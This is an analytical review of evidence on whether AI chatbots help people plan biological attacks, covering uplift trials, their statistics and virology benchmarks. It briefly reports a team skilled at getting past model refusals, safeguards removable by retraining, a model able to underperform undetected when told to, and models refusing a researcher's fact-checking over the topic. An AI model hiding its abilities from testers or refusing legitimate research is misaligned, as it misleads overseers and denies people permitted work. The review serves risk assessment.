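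Researchers who study past weapons programmes tend to see a lack of such know-how as a bigger obstacle than a lack of information. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who compiled an oral history of the American and Soviet programmes, argues in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* that policymakers have wrongly applied lessons from nuclear weapons, where the main barrier is access to materials and technology. Biological equipment is commercially available, so they concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make. She sees expertise and organisation as the harder problems. Sandbrink, drawing on her book, noted that the Soviet and Iraqi programmes struggled to coordinate large teams in secret.

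*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, applies this reasoning to AI and argues that assessments give too much weight to written knowledge and too little to hands-on skill, connecting the stages of development and building an organisation that lasts. A University of Cambridge commentary says that AI may speed up design but that developers still have to test their work repeatedly in the physical world, and it calls the move from design to physical work a "significant pinch point". Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, stresses that delicate laboratory work requires muscle memory and sense memory, which people learn from a mentor rather than by reading.

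The most direct challenge to this view came from RAND. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that safety assessments were wrong to treat the need for tacit knowledge as reassuring. They divided technical skill into separate abilities and argued that a model could give useful guidance on each in words. Their main historical example is a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who made explosives for a 2011 attack by following online sources, choosing between methods and solving problems as they arose. Brent and McKelvey judged his work more complex than the laboratory techniques scientists use with animal viruses.

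They then asked three models from 2024 how to produce a live virus and found the guidance accurate. They concluded that models were "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons".

The Norwegian case is good evidence that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work without a teacher. But it is a single case, chosen because the man succeeded, and it involved chemistry, not living organisms. He also did it before chatbots existed. If the internet was enough for him, tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many experts supposed, but a model may also add less than Brent and McKelvey feared. Specialists judged the answers the models gave Brent and McKelvey, but, as in the MIT exercises, no novice tried to follow them and no one attempted the task with a search engine alone.

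Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Brent and McKelvey stop counting knowledge as tacit once someone puts it into words, so a model that explains an unwritten trick removes part of the barrier, even if it cannot teach manual dexterity. Sandbrink's categories are more useful here. He expected AI to help little with physical skills, such as handling a pipette, until laboratory robots could take over the work. He thought it could help much more with undocumented adjustments to a method and with knowledge that normally comes from bringing several specialists together.

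People at SecureBio think a model can explain much of the important knowledge. The author who replied to 1a3orn recalled that beginners in a synthetic biology laboratory mostly ask senior students which method to use or how to check a result, not how to hold a pipette. A chatbot could probably answer many of those questions. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* went further, warning that models could turn amateurs into capable attackers and citing SecureBio's written virology test as evidence. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, also concluded that models can "substitute for previously tacit knowledge".

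The *International AI Safety Report 2025* is more cautious. Its October update suggested that AI tools and partial automation might spread some laboratory skills that had acted as barriers. It also warned that laboratory evaluations might miss the full complexity of developing a real weapon.

Laboratory trials with novices can show whether a model's advice makes up for missing experience on a particular task. They are a weaker test of the argument from past weapons programmes, because a person who completes every task separately may still fail to combine them into a weapon.

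## Controlled trials of attack planning on paper

Neither MIT exercise had a group that used only a search engine. Researchers at RAND designed their study around such a group. They had teams, some with a chatbot and some without, write complete plans for a biological attack, and asked experts to grade the plans. AI companies have since run their own planning trials. All of these trials assess written plans that nobody tries to carry out.

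### RAND's red-team exercise

RAND published two reports on the exercise under nearly the same title. The first came out in October 2023, before RAND had results to compare. RAND's summary, which is preserved in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, warned that AI "can generate concerning text" but left the effect on real operations to future research. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the report oversimplified what it takes to make a weapon. In a post that DailyAI quoted, he wrote that a chatbot might save a little time over a search engine, but its user would still need to know how to do the hard laboratory work.

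Mouton, Lucas and Guest published the results in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They described four of the more worrying things the models had written and judged that these generally mirrored material already on the internet. Similar text had looked like a warning three months earlier, when there was nothing to compare it with.

Twelve teams of three people played the attackers in four scenarios: a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company preparing the way for a conventional war. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot, model A for one and model B for the other. RAND did not name the models, which both dated from the summer of 2023. Mouton and colleagues assigned the teams at random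 and gave them seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member.

The 45 participants, counting three extra teams, were all researchers, 27 at RAND and 18 at Gryphon. The suggested team had a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone used to working with language models. Some members knew little about past biological attacks. The trial therefore measured what a chatbot adds to a small group of educated people with plenty of time, not what it adds to a lone amateur.

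Eight experts judged the plans. Four scored the plans' biological feasibility and four their operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 (wholly unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored each plan separately, then met for two days. At the meeting, the judge who had given a plan its lowest score explained why, followed by the judge who had given it the highest. After a discussion, everyone scored the plan again.

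Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores into one for viability by taking their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

A plan that scores 3 for biology and 3 for operations gets 3.0 overall. A plan that scores 5 and 1 gets only 2.2, although its ordinary average is also 3. This scoring method suits attack planning because an attack fails if either the biology or the operations fail.

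| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the four teams without one (p = 0.64). Model A's teams scored slightly higher than the internet-only teams and model B's scored lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Only three of the eight teams with a model beat the internet-only team in the same scenario. Two of those three were in the fourth scenario, where the internet-only team may simply have done badly, since it spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise.

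The judges rated no plan satisfactory, which would have taken a score of 7.

Compared with teams without a model, teams with one scored 0.75 points lower on biology and 0.31 points higher on operations, the two halves of the score. Teams with model A came closest to showing uplift, scoring 0.88 points higher on operations (p = 0.14), but the chat logs did not show that they got their better ideas from the model.

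The logs and interviews help to explain the scores. Model A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. One team said the model saved time but offered nothing missing from the literature. Model B refused less often, but it made mistakes that took time to check. The model B team in the first scenario said it had been getting the information it needed, but it received the lowest score of the twelve. People are evidently poor judges of how much a chatbot has helped them, which is another reason to discount the self-reports in the MIT classroom exercise.

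Mouton and colleagues also assigned three extra teams to the third scenario, all with access to a model. Two of these teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of the fifteen. No equally inexperienced team worked with the internet alone, so these scores don't show how much the models helped them, if at all.

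The third extra team had the highest score, 5.24. Its members were experts in getting chatbots to answer questions they normally refuse, and had no background in biology or operations. But the team started and finished late, so only four judges read its plan, and it skipped the formal meeting that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. If the meeting had lowered its score by half a point too, it would have scored about 4.7, below the best regular team.

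RAND also concluded from the logs that the team succeeded because its members read the scientific literature diligently and interpreted it well, and that their skill with chatbots made no difference. One team is not much evidence, but if RAND is right, people without biological training could write a better plan than most of the trained teams by studying published papers. That would be a reason to worry about how much information is public, and it would suggest that the chatbots of 2023 added little to that information.

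### How large an effect RAND could have missed

A p-value of 0.64 means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, 64 percent of the time. The gap is therefore unremarkable. The p-value is not the probability that the models made no difference, and by itself it does not show how large a difference the trial could have missed.

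Mouton and colleagues published enough figures to work that out. They gave a t-value of −0.49. A t-value is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary if RAND repeated the exercise many times with new teams. The standard error is therefore 0.22 ÷ 0.49, or about 0.45 points. With so few teams, a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 2.25 standard errors on each side of the estimate:

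−0.22 ± (2.25 × 0.45) = about −1.2 to +0.8

The scores are consistent with the chatbots having made plans anywhere from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Power rises with the size of the effect and the number of teams, and falls when the teams differ greatly for other reasons. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power. In RAND's trial, an observed difference had to be about 2.25 standard errors to count as significant. To have an 80 percent chance of observing a difference that large, the true effect had to be about 3.1 standard errors. With a standard error of 0.45 points, that is roughly 1.4 points on the nine-point scale.

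Mouton and colleagues gave a lower figure, writing that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0. An observed difference of that size would just have been statistically significant. If the true effect were 1.0, the observed difference would fall below that threshold about half the time, so the trial had about a 50 percent chance of detecting the effect. For a true improvement of half a point, the chance was about one in six.

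They also estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. Based on their own scores, this seems optimistic. An observed gap of 0.22 would be just significant with about sixteen times as many teams, and 80 percent power to detect a difference of that size would take more than thirty times as many.

"No significant difference" is therefore a much weaker claim than "no difference", but readers often confuse the two. Lizka (2024) made the stronger claim in the title of an Effective Altruism Forum post, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, but described the result accurately in the text. RAND went further in its press release, stating that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" by non-state actors. Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought this probably overstated a result that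 concerned only planning.

Mouton and colleagues correctly wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". But they also wrote that attack planning was beyond the ability of the models of the time. Twelve scores can't establish that, though the chat logs gave the claim some further support.

The trial gives no sign that the models helped, though it is too small to rule out that they helped a bit. The best estimate of their effect is slightly negative, and five of the eight teams with a model did worse than the team without one. Even an effect at the top of the confidence interval would raise the average plan's score only from 3.5 to about 4.3, and a plan that scores 4 still has "multiple flaws" on the judges' scale.

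### What the comparison left out

The most common complaint was about safeguards. In a reply to Lizka, Chris Leong pointed out that the teams had used models with safeguards on, so the result might not apply to a model whose weights anyone can download and alter. Another commenter, aogara, agreed that RAND should have included models without safeguards but doubted that this would have changed much, because the chatbot did not account for the score of the team that was best at getting around refusals. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested such models. They thought that these models might have been less capable in 2023, and that later ones could be both more capable and less restricted.

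Leong's point seems the stronger of the two for model A. When the model refused requests, its users went back to the internet, and a team that mostly uses the internet will score much like an internet-only team. The trial was a fair test of the two products as companies then offered them, but a weaker test of the knowledge contained in the underlying models.

Agustín Covarrubias objected that RAND had mostly tested researchers, while he was more worried about people with money but no expertise. Lizka pointed him to the two inexperienced teams. He welcomed the extra data but noted that those teams had no comparison group.

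The limit of 80 hours per person may also have hidden a benefit of using a chatbot. If a chatbot mainly saves time, teams without one could make up the difference by reading. A shorter exercise would be more likely to detect the time saved, though real plotters might have months.

Walsh added that policymakers cannot generalise from a trial of unnamed models, because nobody can tell which features of a model made it more or less helpful. He also thought that reducing each plan to a number wasted information. Every plan failed, but perhaps for different reasons, and comparing them might show where defences would do most good.

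Mouton and colleagues observed that a team's membership seemed to affect its score more than whether it had a chatbot. Teams differed in how much they thought their scenario demanded and in how much they knew about the relevant research. Removing such differences raises statistical power without adding participants. For future trials, Mouton and colleagues proposed giving every team the same background information and splitting the two broad scores into finer ones.

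Dean Abele, another commenter on the forum, asked why a chatbot should be more useful to an attacker than an instruction manual. Jeff Kaufman answered that no such manual exists, because the people who could write one know better than to do so, and that a reader who gets stuck can't ask a manual questions. His answer is a good account of what a capable chatbot might add, but the teams in RAND's trial rarely got that kind of help.

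### From mild uplift to reported multiples

OpenAI published its own trial in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a week after RAND. It had many more participants than RAND's trial and simpler tasks. According to *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the participants were 50 experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet and GPT-4. Each person worked alone on tasks that covered the main stages of creating a biological threat.

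On a ten-point scale for accuracy, participants with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 points among students. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that the effect was too small to be conclusive.

Critics argued over OpenAI's use of the Bonferroni correction, a statistical adjustment for running multiple tests. A researcher who runs ten independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false positive, even if there is no real effect. The correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the ten must reach 0.5 percent. Walsh noted that OpenAI's results would have been statistically significant without it.

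Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, called OpenAI's use of the correction "extremely dubious". He argued that people with GPT-4 had been more accurate in nearly every condition and that 0.88 points was a lot. He had a good point about the pattern, because the correction guards against picking one lucky result out of many and is harsh when most of the results point the same way. It also reduces statistical power, which matters more than usual when a company is deciding whether its product is dangerous, since a missed effect could do far more harm than the extra caution that follows a false alarm.

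The correction did not change the estimates, which are more informative than whether they were statistically significant. GPT-4 probably helped the experts somewhat in OpenAI's trial. The experts gained more than the beginners (0.88 versus 0.25), which might suggest that chatbots help trained people more, but with about 25 people in each half of each group, the difference could easily be chance.

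The scoring may also have hidden some of the effect. Walsh explained that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, even if they were all correct. This reflects the fact that one missing step can stop a real attempt, but it gives someone who made a single early mistake much the same score as someone who found nothing.

Anthropic has reported the largest effects, though it found no significant uplift in a 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts in three groups. In 2025, with eight to ten people in each group, it reported that participants with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without a model, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well. These figures come from *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which compares earlier trials.

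These numbers are second-hand and should be treated with some caution. Gupta and colleagues write in one place that the earlier OpenAI and Anthropic assessments lacked control groups, but their table lists both as controlled trials. They also write that RAND tested GPT-4, although RAND never named its models.

Multiples are also hard to interpret without the underlying scores. The same multiple on RAND's scale would have required the average plan to improve from 3.5 to 8.9, which is almost flawless. A large multiple is much easier to reach in a trial where people without a model score low.

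Groups of eight to ten people are also small enough for one exceptional participant to change the result, and the table gives no margin of error for Anthropic's multiples. Those multiples are still the clearest sign of uplift in any of the planning trials. The models were about two years newer than RAND's, so it is quite possible that chatbots had gone from little use to real use in planning, though the size of that change is much less certain than the precise figure of 2.53 suggests.

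### Beginners with newer models

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon or the research firm Nemesys Insights, ran a far larger trial, in which 527 people planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 139 who planned biological attacks had to have taken at least one relevant university-level course but not finished a biology degree. The researchers excluded people with no training, who they thought could not act on a model's advice, and experts, who they thought did not need it.

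The trial had three groups. The first spent one day planning with an ordinary search engine and a second day improving the plan with a model. The second planned for one day with only the search engine. The third had the model from the start. Comparing the groups made it possible to measure separately how much the model helped people write a plan from nothing and improve an existing one.

Participants played a lone attacker with $7,500. The researchers assigned the weapon and the target, so the results do not measure any help a model might give with those choices. The first day lasted six hours and the second four.

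At least two technical experts and two specialists in security or terrorism graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used a model. Staff removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" beforehand. RAND's judges worked hard to agree on their scores, but this trial did more to keep judges from guessing which group a plan came from.

Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that an improvement would count as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Biological plans did not meet this standard, and the researchers wrote that biology showed the least uplift of the four weapon types. Only radiological weapons met it. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters and retested it, which suggests that the unnamed model was Amazon's own.

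The standard is strict, because a model that greatly helped people write new plans but did nothing for existing ones would not meet it. Even so, this is better evidence of little or no effect than RAND's trial. Before the correction, comparing 49 new plans made with the model to 90 made without it gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much plans typically vary). RAND's trial needed a difference about three times as large.

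The experts' grades also show how subjective such judgements are. Technical experts and security specialists read the same biological plans made with the model, but the technical experts put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 7 percent and the security specialists put it at 25 percent. For mass casualties, the figures were 2.6 and about 20 percent. The comparison between people with and without a model can still be valid, because the disagreement affects both sides, but the percentages themselves are poor estimates of danger.

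In the same trial, experts rated the model's biological instruction at least as good as a specialist teacher's in 19 percent of cases. A model can apparently give expert-level advice without much improving its users' plans. Perhaps the users did not ask the right questions, or could have found enough information with a search engine.

The smallest of these trials compared two models. The AI company Reflection ran it before releasing the weights of its model Beam, and reported it in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Twenty people with no university training in science or technology had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus in a laboratory. Ten used Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were already public. Nemesys Insights developed a marking scheme with outside specialists, and one expert used it to mark all the plans.

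People with Beam averaged 0.4 points and people with Kimi K3 averaged 6.6. But nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1.

Reflection acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant, but concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices. The trial could not show this, because nobody worked with the internet alone. It tested marginal risk only in the narrow sense of whether Beam would add anything to what people could already do with a rival's model. The many zeros suggest that five hours with a model is seldom enough for a complete beginner, but the single score of 56 is a reason for concern. When the fear is of a rare catastrophe, the best plan in a group may matter more than the average one, and a trial with ten people in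 each group gives almost no idea how often such a plan would turn up.

The comparison may also have measured the models' willingness to help more than their ability. In a separate test by Reflection, Beam refused about 65 percent of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36 percent. Refusals give less protection when anyone can download and retrain the model, as Gopal and colleagues had shown with Llama 2.

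### How the trials compare

| Trial | Participants | Model | Comparison group | Outcome | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 12 teams of three researchers, plus three extra teams | Two unnamed models from summer 2023 | Internet only | 3.30 with a model, 3.52 without, out of 9; not significant | RAND, from gifts and operating income |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | GPT-4 | Internet only | Up 0.88 (experts) and 0.25 (students) out of 10; not significant after correction | OpenAI |
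| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Claude 3 | Control group in a three-group trial | No significant uplift | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 people per group | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | No model | 2.53 times and 1.70 times as high | Anthropic |
| Amazon, 2026 (biology only) | 139 people with some biology training | Unnamed pre-release model | Search engine only | No material uplift | Amazon |
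| Reflection, 2026 | 20 people without science training | Beam | Kimi K3; no internet-only group | Averages of 0.4 (Beam) and 6.6 (Kimi K3); both medians zero | Reflection |

Every trial in the table except RAND's was run by a company testing its own model. Walsh saw no easy way round this, because having its own money does not automatically give a nonprofit access to unreleased or modified models. OpenAI could use a modified version of GPT-4 in its trial, while RAND's teams had to work around model safeguards.

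The results do not consistently match the funders' interests. Anthropic reported the largest uplift, from its own product. RAND, whose largest private funder had long worried about engineered pandemics, reported no uplift. Reflection ran the weakest trial, and its conclusion did suit its plans, since it was about to release Beam's weights.

The results in the table, which show no uplift in 2023, a good deal in 2025 and little in 2026, are hard to read as a trend because the trials differed so much. Participants ranged from professional researchers to people with no science training, they had anywhere from a few hours to several weeks, and the marking schemes had little in common. Ulrik Horn, another commenter on Lizka's post, suggested repeating RAND's exercise with older and newer models to see whether chatbots were moving from unhelpful to neutral and might go further. Of these trials,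 Anthropic's from 2025 comes closest to that. It tested two models of different strength against the same kind of control group, and the stronger model had the larger effect, though each group had at most ten people.

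## Written tests of virology and laboratory knowledge

The planning trials were mostly small and hard to compare. Benchmarks avoid both problems because testers can ask every new model the same few hundred questions. The best known in this field is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, on which the leading models of 2026 score more than twice as high as the average virologist.

### How SecureBio built its test

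Many earlier benchmarks asked for facts that a student could memorise. SecureBio wanted to measure something closer to tacit knowledge, such as the advice a researcher gets from a colleague when an experiment fails. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how its staff worked with the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research, some of them through a scientific conference. The recruits had nearly six years of experience on average.

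A group of 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions about problems from their own laboratories. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. People from outside the field then tried to answer the questions using web searches, and SecureBio dropped the ones they answered correctly. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

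The web-search step makes the test more relevant to marginal risk than a quiz, because a model that does well gives answers that laypeople could not find with a search engine.

SecureBio left general laboratory methods out of the test, along with a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. The test covers standard techniques that researchers use every day for legitimate work, and SecureBio acknowledges that it "does not measure hazardousness per se".

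According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Someone guessing at random would have a one in 16 chance of getting credit on a question with four statements and a one in 1,024 chance on a question with ten.

This rule also makes scores look low. Suppose a question has seven statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 80 percent of the time. The chance of getting the whole question right is only

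0.80⁷ = 0.21, or 21 percent.

Someone who judges each statement correctly 92 percent of the time would score

0.92⁷ = 0.56, or 56 percent.

These results are close to the real scores of the virologists and of the best models in 2026. The calculation is rough because it assumes that mistakes on different statements are independent. But it suggests that the experts were right about most statements, and that a large gap in scores can come from a smaller gap in accuracy on individual statements.

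### The comparison with virologists

SecureBio recruited 36 virologists to measure how well people do on the test. Each answered questions in the areas they had named as their strongest, with internet access, and they averaged 22.1 percent. SecureBio published the results in April 2025. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8 percent on the whole test.

Those two figures cover different sets of questions, so SecureBio also compared the models with each expert on the questions that expert had answered. On that measure, o3 beat 94 percent of the virologists, or about 34 of the 36. The first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before anyone published a test that could show this. After the results came out, xAI added safeguards to its models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*.

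Specialists did surprisingly badly in their own fields. SecureBio says this is because the correct answers are the ones a few virologists agreed on, and individuals are worse at identifying the consensus than its staff had expected. A model trained on papers, patents and online forums has learned from the views of hundreds of specialists and is good at predicting what they would agree on.

If so, the test compares one person with something closer to a committee, although researchers who get stuck normally ask several colleagues. The choice of comparison matters a great deal. In a different test, which has 60 questions written with Gryphon, OpenAI takes its experts' most common answer as the group's answer, and the group scores 80 percent.

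SecureBio's staff also noticed that the models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers on a few questions. Either the models or the experts may be wrong in such cases, and it will become harder to tell which as models improve.

### Scores in 2026

| Who took the test | Results published | Score | Share of experts beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists in their own fields | April 2025 | 22.1% | |
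| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | April 2025 | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | All |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% | All |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8% | Not given |

SecureBio measured all of these scores except the one for Mythos 5.1, which comes from Anthropic. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to beat every virologist who had taken the test. According to OpenAI's published summary of SecureBio's pre-release assessment, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score SecureBio had seen. Astra scored almost the same, 57.7 percent, on a second version of the test.

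Differences of a few points between recent models mean little. Astra scored 55.8 percent when OpenAI ran the test, two points below SecureBio's result. When Anthropic updated the software it uses to run the test, Claude Opus 5's score dropped from 59 to 55 percent and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56 to 59, which reversed their ranking even though the models were the same.

The way refusals are counted can make a larger difference. Astra answered 63 percent of OpenAI's 60-question test correctly, the equivalent of 38 questions, but avoided giving a full answer to about 16 others. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get an upper limit on the model's knowledge, which raises the score to 90 percent. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, which would give about 86 percent. This can mislead when a model refuses most of a test. Claude Opus 4 beat GPT-5.5 on one of SecureBio's other tests, but it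 answered less than 10 percent of the questions, and those may have been the easier ones.

SecureBio runs these tests with the company's biological content filters switched off, so the scores reflect a model's underlying knowledge more than what an ordinary user could get from it. It tests the safeguards separately. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the released model refused 66 percent of high-risk requests, compared with more than 90 percent for the best models, and correctly answered 99 percent of harmless ones.

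### The other tests that companies use

By mid-2025, benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. These estimates come from *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review of eight companies written for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Berg found no published information on biological testing from four of the companies: xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

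The review covers two other public benchmarks that companies often used. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and researchers designed it partly to help make models forget such knowledge. LAB-Bench, by the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model would be a useful assistant for biology in general. One part, ProtocolQA, contains questions about how to fix errors that FutureHouse introduced into published laboratory instructions.

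Ho and Berg thought SecureBio's test was much more informative than either. Many questions in the weapons benchmark reminded them of a science quiz, and someone with a faulty version of a published method could look up the correct one. Ho and Berg were not completely independent of SecureBio, since they thanked its Seth Donoughe, among others, for comments on the review, but their reasons are sound without his endorsement.

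Both older benchmarks are also close to saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer show which is better. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o1 scored about 87 percent on the weapons benchmark, compared with 60 percent for human experts.

SecureBio has responded by writing harder tests and keeping them private, so that the questions are less likely to end up in training data. One test covers standard methods in molecular biology, and another covers the pathogens that specialists consider most open to misuse. A third, World Class Bio, has 96 questions on knowledge that only a few specialists have, and graders mark the written answers against a list of points that each answer must include or avoid. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all three tests. Astra, a newer model, scored 61.6 percent on World Class Bio,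 six points below Sol.

OpenAI uses four written tests for its lower biological threshold: SecureBio's virology test, the 60 questions written with Gryphon, and two on finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. To pass most of them, a model must beat the score of an expert who does better than 80 percent of colleagues. Astra passed three of the four, although it passed the Gryphon test only when OpenAI counted refusals as correct.

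The test Astra failed should have been among the easier ones, because it deals with well-known published methods. OpenAI took 108 questions from ProtocolQA and removed the multiple-choice options. Astra scored 41 percent, against 54 percent for the strong expert. According to AI Frontiers, the much older o3 scored 78 percent on ProtocolQA in 2025, one point below the average expert. Choosing the right answer from a list is evidently much easier than producing it, and real laboratory problems don't come with a list. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's other test of this kind also asks for written answers, and Astra beat the strong expert on it by 48 percent to 36. That test deals with methods that scientists had never published.

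RAND has also done its own testing. Ho and Berg counted more than 30 language models across RAND's analyses, far more than a company usually covers when it reports on its own products. They trusted results from outside testers such as RAND and SecureBio more than the companies' own, although outside testers publish less often.

Besides question-and-answer tests, SecureBio gives models tasks to carry out on a computer. In one, the model reads a scientific paper about a biological AI tool and tries to rebuild the tool. A version of Astra without safety training reached 83 percent of the original tools' performance, compared with 69 percent for Sol on the same tasks. Rebuilding a tool is closer to real work than a written test, but it involves no physical experiment.

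### What a score can and cannot establish

Ho and Berg pointed out that a low score on these tests is more informative than a high one. A model that does badly probably adds little to the danger, because an attacker would still face the important obstacle of solving laboratory problems. A model that does well may or may not be dangerous, because several other obstacles may remain.

Suppose that 20 of 100 models would substantially help an amateur attacker and 80 would not. All 20 dangerous models pass a virology test, and so do 20 of the harmless ones. A model that fails is then certainly harmless, and one that passes has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous. If the other 60 harmless models improve enough to pass but remain harmless, a model that passes has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, the same as before the test.

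SecureBio's virology test no longer affects companies' decisions much, because they can predict the result for any leading new model. Anthropic treats a score as notable if it matches the experts' average of 22.1 percent, and OpenAI's bar is 31 percent. o3 had already passed both in April 2025. Anthropic wrote that it would treat Mythos 5 as having reached the lower biological threshold unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests because models may have saturated them.

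Raising the thresholds would not necessarily make the tests better at identifying danger. AI Frontiers objected in 2025 that companies were setting thresholds so high that a virologist skilled enough to do serious harm could fall below them. About four in five virologists would fall below OpenAI's threshold.

A low score is less reassuring than it used to be. It shows that a model lacks an ability only if the model tried to answer correctly and the testers drew out its best performance. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on what a model can do. It also found that Astra could underperform on tests without being detected when instructed to do so. OpenAI has not reported that Astra did this in its biology tests.

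In their AI Frontiers article, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that high scores are a warning because the world has only a few hundred virologists from top programmes, while chatbots could give the same skills to hundreds of millions of people. They concluded that public models had already increased the risk by orders of magnitude.

That conclusion assumes that access to a model that can answer a virologist's questions gives an amateur a virologist's skills, which the test does not measure. An amateur would still have to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it accurately and carry out the advice. SecureBio admits that asking such detailed questions already takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that the test covers the problems on which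 people are most likely to fail without an experienced guide. This argument is reasonable, but only trials in which novices use the models can test it.

The amateur would also have to recognise bad advice. A model that scores 58 percent gets something wrong in about two answers out of five. In Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. The reviewers found dose figures that were guesses and quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten. A model with the same score may therefore help a trained biologist more than the novice described in the lower thresholds.

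Ho and Berg listed two further obstacles that the companies' evaluations hardly covered: manual laboratory skill, which a written question cannot test, and getting access to a well-equipped laboratory without attracting attention. They were unsure how much weight either deserves, since many people already work in such laboratories and biosecurity specialists do not seem to treat manual skill as more important than the other barriers.

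Anthropic gives less weight to impressive test results because it has observed that what AI can do in real settings tends to lag behind its performance on tasks with clear, measurable answers. It knows this effect best from software engineering and expects it in biology too. It also plans to drop one of SecureBio's automated design tasks, because a high score may not mean that the designs would work biologically.

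Researchers now study the gap between test scores and real danger directly. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduced a review of hundreds of papers on what these evaluations measure and how far that is from an estimate of real risk. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, spent years at Signature Science, a contractor that helped build two of Anthropic's virology tasks, so the concern exists within the field and not just among its critics. When he asked AI agents to check the review's facts, nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject, a practical example of the gap between models' knowledge and what they will do.

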